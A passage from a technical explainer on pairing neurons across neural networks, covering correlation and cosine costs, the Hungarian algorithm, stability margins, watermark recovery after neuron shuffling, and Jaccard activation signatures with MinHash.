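| c | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.10 |

Sorting the neurons by mean activation gives the order 3, 2, 1 in one layer and c, a, b in the other. Matching by rank therefore pairs neuron 2, which responds to code, with neuron a, which responds to French. It also pairs neuron 1, which responds to French, with neuron b, which responds to code.

To match the neurons instead, a researcher first chooses a measure of similarity, such as the correlation between two neurons' activations. One minus the correlation then serves as a cost. It is 0 for activations that rise and fall in proportion, about 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for exactly opposite ones. The next step is to compute the cost of every possible pair:

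| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.63 | 0.002 |

The last step is to pick one entry from each row and each column so that their sum is as small as possible. This is the assignment problem:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,\pi(j)}$$

Here π(j) is the partner of neuron j. The best choice pairs 1 with a, 2 with b and 3 with c, for a total of 0.002. Pairing by sorting gives a total of 2.67.

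Three neurons have only six possible pairings, but wide layers have far too many to check. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the layer's width. It first subtracts the smallest entry in each row from the whole row. Every pairing uses exactly one entry per row, so all totals fall by the same amount and the best pairing stays the same. The algorithm then does the same for the columns. If it can pick a zero in every row without using a column twice, those zeros give the best pairing, since no entry is negative. Otherwise it keeps adding to and subtracting from whole rows and columns until it can.

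Matching each neuron separately to its most similar counterpart is simpler, but two neurons may be matched to the same one. Suppose neuron 1 has a dissimilarity of 0.10 to a and 0.15 to b, and neuron 2 has 0.12 to a and 0.60 to b. Both are most similar to a, but pairing neuron 1 with a and neuron 2 with b gives a total of 0.70, while swapping them gives 0.27. A neuron's partner in the best overall pairing therefore isn't always its most similar counterpart, and like a rank, it can change because of other neurons.

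### Comparing weights or activations

Researchers can match neurons by their weights without any input data. But each incoming weight belongs to a particular neuron in the previous layer, so if that layer is also shuffled, they have to undo its permutation first. They can do this layer by layer, though a mistake in one layer then affects the comparison in the next. They also have to normalise the neurons if the comparison depends on the size of the weights.

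In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa introduced three algorithms that align one network's neurons with those of a reference network so that the two can be merged. One of the algorithms compares only weights. After alignment, two independently trained ResNets had no loss barrier between them on CIFAR-10, which they believe was the first such result. They also give a counterexample showing that permutations cannot always bring two trained networks into the same basin.

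A cost based on activations works even if earlier layers are shuffled, because both networks receive the same inputs. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) work one layer at a time. They correlate the activations of every neuron in one network with those of every neuron in the other, solve the assignment problem, and reorder the layer along with the next layer's incoming weights. They credit the correlation cost to Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2016).

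They also tried minimising the squared distance between pre-activations, which is easier to analyse mathematically. Both methods helped them find better-performing networks along a curve between two trained ones, but correlating the activations after the nonlinearity worked better. This comparison measures how well the networks combine and, as with the loss barrier, a good result doesn't prove that every neuron is matched correctly.

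Matching neurons by their activations also ignores how their outputs affect later layers, so a researcher who cares about that effect should include the outgoing weights in the similarity measure. In gated layers, researchers should make the signs of the linear branches consistent before matching, because a reversed sign turns a correlation of 1 into −1.

### How much change a pairing survives

Suppose a small weight change moves every cost by at most e. The total for N pairs then moves by at most Ne. In the worst case, the best pairing's total rises by Ne while the runner-up's falls by Ne. The best pairing is therefore safe if

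$$C_{\text{runner-up}} - C_{\text{best}} > 2Ne$$

The left side is the margin. To find the runner-up, a researcher can forbid each of the N chosen pairs in turn, solve the problem again each time, and keep the lowest-cost result. This works because any other pairing must leave out at least one chosen pair. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* (2020) also forces or forbids single pairs, then divides the resulting differences in cost by 2N to get a safe change for each cost.

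In the three-neuron example, the second-best pairing still matches neuron 1 with a, but matches 2 with c and 3 with b, for a total cost of 1.33. The best pairing therefore stays the best as long as no cost changes by more than about 0.22. By contrast, sorting failed because the means of neurons 1 and 2 were only 0.05 apart.

The rule is too strict to be useful for wide layers. Suppose activations are normally distributed and researchers estimate correlations from 10,000 inputs. The typical error for an unrelated pair is 0.01, but a layer of 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million pairs, and the largest error among them is about 0.054. The rule would then require a margin of about 440. But the margin can't exceed 4, because exchanging the partners of two neurons changes only two costs, and no cost exceeds 2.

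A better rule ignores the pairs that two pairings share, because their costs cancel out. If an alternative pairing gives k neurons new partners, its total cost needs to be only 2ke higher for the chosen pairing to be safe against it. The whole pairing is therefore safe if every neuron's chosen cost is at least 2e below all the other costs in its row, with no exact ties at that limit. In the 4,096-neuron example, that is a gap of about 0.11 per neuron, regardless of the layer's width. This test is sufficient but not necessary, since a pairing can be safe even if some neurons aren't matched to their lowest-cost partners.

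Such gaps are plausible because unrelated neurons usually have very different weights. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons with 4,096 random weights each, and every weight changes by about 1%. If the neurons are sorted by their first weight, each one swaps order with about 13 others on average. But each neuron's new weights have a cosine of 0.99995 with its old ones, while the most similar of the other neurons typically has a cosine of only about 0.06, so matching by cosine would recover every neuron.

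Trained neurons can resemble each other much more closely than random ones, so researchers still have to compute the margin for the layers they compare. No minimum margin holds for all cost matrices, because the tolerance can be arbitrarily small when the two best solutions nearly tie. *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem* (2026) explains this limit and derives guarantees that hold with some probability when the costs contain random noise.

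### Neurons without a margin

If a layer contains two identical neurons, they have the same cost with every possible partner. Swapping their partners doesn't change the total cost, so the margin is zero. If the two neurons are nearly identical, the margin is small.

Whether two neurons count as duplicates depends on the similarity measure. *Find the Lady* reports two neurons in a VGG-16 image classifier whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 on the plotted inputs, although their weights had a cosine similarity of −0.02. Their pre-activations differed, but the activation function removed the difference. Matching by activations on those inputs can't tell such neurons apart, but matching by weights easily can.

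Dead neurons, which don't fire on any input in the sample, all have the same activations. Their correlation with anything is undefined, because computing it means dividing zero by zero. If the program substitutes a fixed value, all dead neurons get the same similarity scores. Neurons that fire on every input also look identical if the researcher records only whether they are on or off, but their activations still vary, so the researcher can distinguish them by correlation.

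Two dead neurons reduce the whole layer's margin to zero, even if every other pair is clear. A margin for each pair, measured as how much the total rises when that pair is forbidden, is therefore more useful to report. Duplicates are best reported as a group, for example "neuron 17 corresponds to neuron 203 or 388".

### Recovering shuffled neurons

*Find the Lady* tests matching on networks whose correct pairing is known. It aims to protect watermarks, which are signatures that developers hide in a network's weights to prove ownership. Shuffling the neurons makes such a signature unreadable without changing the network's output. To read it again, the owner has to restore the neurons' order using a saved copy of the original network.

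The researchers first tried to rank the neurons in a layer of VGG-16 by the sum of their absolute weights. The smallest gap between two of these sums was about 0.00001. Rounding the weights to fewer bits changed the order before it reduced the network's accuracy.

Ranking the neurons by their responses to a single learned input left gaps of more than 1 between responses. But after 1% more training, the ranking put only 10% of the neurons back in their original positions, so the responses had evidently changed by more than the gaps. Using a separate input for each neuron worked reliably, but storing the inputs took more memory than the network itself.

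The final method computes the cosine between each original neuron's incoming weights and those of every neuron in the shuffled layer, then matches each original neuron to the one with the highest cosine. This is simpler than solving the assignment problem, but it can match two original neurons to the same counterpart.

The method was tested on nine architectures by shuffling the neurons in the next-to-last layer and changing the weights. The table shows the share of neurons it recovered in three of the networks, with each network's error in brackets. Noise is relative to the standard deviation of the layer's weights.

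| Change | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | YOLO-v5n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling only | 100% (10%) | 100% (24%) | 100% (49%) |
| 10% more training | 100% (10%) | 100% (23%) | 100% (46%) |
| Noise of size 1 | 100% (10%) | 100% (25%) | 76% (79%) |
| Noise of size 10 | 94% (57%) | 13% (93%) | 5% (99%) |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 100% (10%) | 100% (24%) | 100% (49%) |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 100% (11%) | 100% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
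| Removing the smallest 91% of weights | 100% (11%) | 99% (26%) | 66% (50%) |
| Removing the smallest 98% of weights | 100% (18%) | 93% (31%) | 36% (53%) |

The method recovered every neuron in all nine architectures after fine-tuning, which is the most relevant test for comparing nearly identical models. With noise and rounding, it mostly failed only after the network had stopped working well.

The noise results fit a simple estimate. If noise of relative size Ω is added to a neuron's weights, their cosine with the original weights falls to about 1/√(1 + Ω²), which is 0.10 for Ω = 10. The cosine between unrelated neurons with d weights averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. ResNet-50's last convolution has 2,048 neurons with 512 weights each, so the best of the 2,047 wrong candidates typically reaches 0.15. The right neuron should then be the closest match about 13% of the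 time, and the researchers measured the same rate. For Ω = 6, the estimate is 61% and the measured value is 57%. Neurons with more incoming weights should be easier to recover, because cosines between unrelated neurons shrink as d grows.

Removing small weights, or pruning, is the main exception. In YOLO-v5n, an object detector, removing 91% of the layer's weights barely changed the error, but the method could no longer match a third of the neurons. The researchers attribute this to connections that let information bypass the layer. A network can therefore perform well after pruning even if some of its neurons are no longer recognisable.

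Cosine similarity also misses changes in scale. If an attacker multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number without adjusting its outgoing weights, the cosine stays at 1 but the network behaves differently. The researchers demonstrated this with a network that no longer detected a pedestrian after the change. They recommend comparing the norms as well, since a neuron can be identified by a cosine of 1 even if its weights have been rescaled.

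### Matching by activation signatures

In all of these tests, the changed network descended from the original. Kutomanov instead matches separately trained networks, using only whether each neuron is on or off. A neuron's activation signature is a list of zeros and ones that records on which inputs of a fixed sample it fires. The cost of pairing two neurons is the Jaccard distance between their signatures:

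$$d_J = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs on which both fire}}{\text{inputs on which at least one fires}}$$

If one neuron fires on 100 inputs, another fires on 110, and 90 of those inputs activate both, then 120 inputs activate at least one of the two. The Jaccard distance between the neurons is therefore 1 − 90/120 = 0.25.

A small weight change affects this distance only through sign flips, so the distance usually stays small. If a neuron fires on 500,000 of a million inputs, 318 flips move it about 0.0006 from its earlier signature. Two unrelated neurons that each fire half the time are 0.67 apart.

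The distance is much less informative for neurons that fire nearly all the time. If two unrelated neurons each fire on 99% of inputs, both fire on about 98%, so their distance is only 0.02. For neurons that rarely fire, the distance can be large even when little has changed. A neuron that fires on ten inputs in the sample moves 0.1 from its old signature if it stops firing on one of them.

Comparing every pair of neurons between two layers of 2,048 takes about eight trillion operations if each signature covers two million inputs. Kutomanov shortens the signatures with MinHash, which puts the inputs in a random order and records the first one on which each neuron fires. Two neurons have the same record if and only if both fire on the first input that activates either of them. The probability of this is one minus their Jaccard distance, so the fraction of K random orders in which their records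 differ estimates the distance. With K = 512, the comparison takes about 4,000 times fewer operations.

The sample may not need to be so large. The figure of two million comes from a bound for estimating how often each of 2,048 neurons fires, to within 5 percentage points and with 99% confidence. But that bound covers every possible neuron with a 512-dimensional input. For 2,048 fixed neurons and randomly drawn inputs, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires only about 2,600 inputs. Neurons that rarely fire need more, since an error of 5 points is useless for a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs.

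To test the method, Kutomanov trained two networks to decide whether a point in the plane lies inside an ellipse. Each had 32 hidden neurons and reached about 99% accuracy. Kutomanov computed the neurons' signatures on 16,000 points spread evenly over a square and used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best pairing. The reported average distance between paired neurons was 0.1696 with hashing and 0.1560 with the exact signatures, but the distances in the published lists of pairs average 0.180 and 0.183, respectively.

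Kutomanov takes the low average as a sign that the layers are functionally similar, but some pairs differ greatly. By the exact distances, 16 of the 32 pairs are less than 0.1 apart, but seven are more than 0.3 apart, including two above 0.8. The experiment also has no baseline, such as a pair of untrained networks. With only two inputs, 32 random boundaries would often lie close to one another by chance, so some of the similarity may not come from training.

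Hashing changed the partners of four neurons, although the networks and the sample stayed the same. With hashing, neurons 4 and 6 in the first network were paired with neurons 3 and 29 in the second, at a total distance of 0.748. With the exact signatures, neuron 4 was paired with 29 and neuron 6 with 3, for a total of 0.735. At these distances, a single hashed estimate is typically off by about 0.02, which is enough to reverse a difference of 0.013.

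The other two neurons, 19 and 28, also swapped matches, but their distances were between 0.76 and 0.83 in both pairings. They probably have no real counterparts, and the algorithm pairs them only because they are left over.

Kutomanov argues that activation signatures are more robust to small weight changes than sorted weights. The sign-flip calculation supports this for most neurons, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it compares two finished networks and includes no small perturbations or checkpoints from a single run.

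### Choosing a procedure

How to pair neurons depends mainly on whether the two models have a common ancestor.

| Comparison | Starting point | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Index | Self-match test |
| Fine-tuned or quantized copy | Index | Cosine and norm of the weights |
| Pruned copy | Original index, from the list of surviving neurons | Activations on the same inputs |
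| Two fine-tuned copies of one model | Index | Comparison of each copy with the original |
| Copy with neurons in an unknown order | Matching by weights | Norms, and the output after undoing the permutation |
| Models from different seeds | Matching by activations | Margins, unmatched neurons and a second sample |

When the models share indices, matching should only serve as a check. Accepting every new match could swap near-duplicate neurons that were already labeled correctly. It's safer to keep a neuron's index unless another neuron matches better by more than the estimated error.

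A model's ancestry isn't always documented. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) includes a test that uses neuron matching to check whether two models are related. To look for false alarms, the researchers trained two language models on the same data, with different starting weights and data orders, and compared them after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The test's p-values varied widely, as they should for unrelated models, so similar training alone didn't make the models look related. If most neurons match best at their own index, that is also strong evidence of a common ancestor, unless someone has reordered the neurons in one of the files.

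For models without shared indices, researchers should let neurons go unmatched by adding dummy partners to the cost matrix, with a fixed penalty for each neuron assigned to one. With a penalty of 0.3 per neuron, leaving both members of a pair unmatched adds 0.6, so the two pairs at 0.82 in Kutomanov's experiment would be broken up. Researchers should set the penalty using a control, such as matching one layer to a copy of the other in which the activations no longer line up with the inputs. Real pairs should be clearly more similar than pairs in the control.

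It also helps to repeat the matching on a second sample that shares no inputs with the first. Pairs that change between samples are either near-ties or depend on inputs that are rare in one of the samples. Tatro and colleagues got the same alignment for CIFAR-100 networks with 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 inputs. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker test than using separate samples if the smaller samples were part of the larger ones. A second sample also can't identify the partners of neurons that stay silent on both.

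With three or more models, researchers can compare direct matches with chained ones. If neuron 17 in model A matches neuron 203 in B directly, then matching from A to C and then from C to B should also lead to 203. If it doesn't, at least one of the matches is unreliable, or C has no counterpart to the neuron. Direct and chained matches disagreed for most neurons in the networks that Sharma and colleagues aligned. Errors also add up along a chain, so if each match has an independent 95% chance of being right, all the matches in a chain of ten are right about 60% of the time.

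Within one training run, direct and chained matches can disagree even if both are correct. In the half turn of neurons P and Q, chained matching pairs P with itself, while direct matching pairs it with Q, which now does what P did at the start. A researcher needs the chained match to study how P changed and the direct match to reuse an old description of P.
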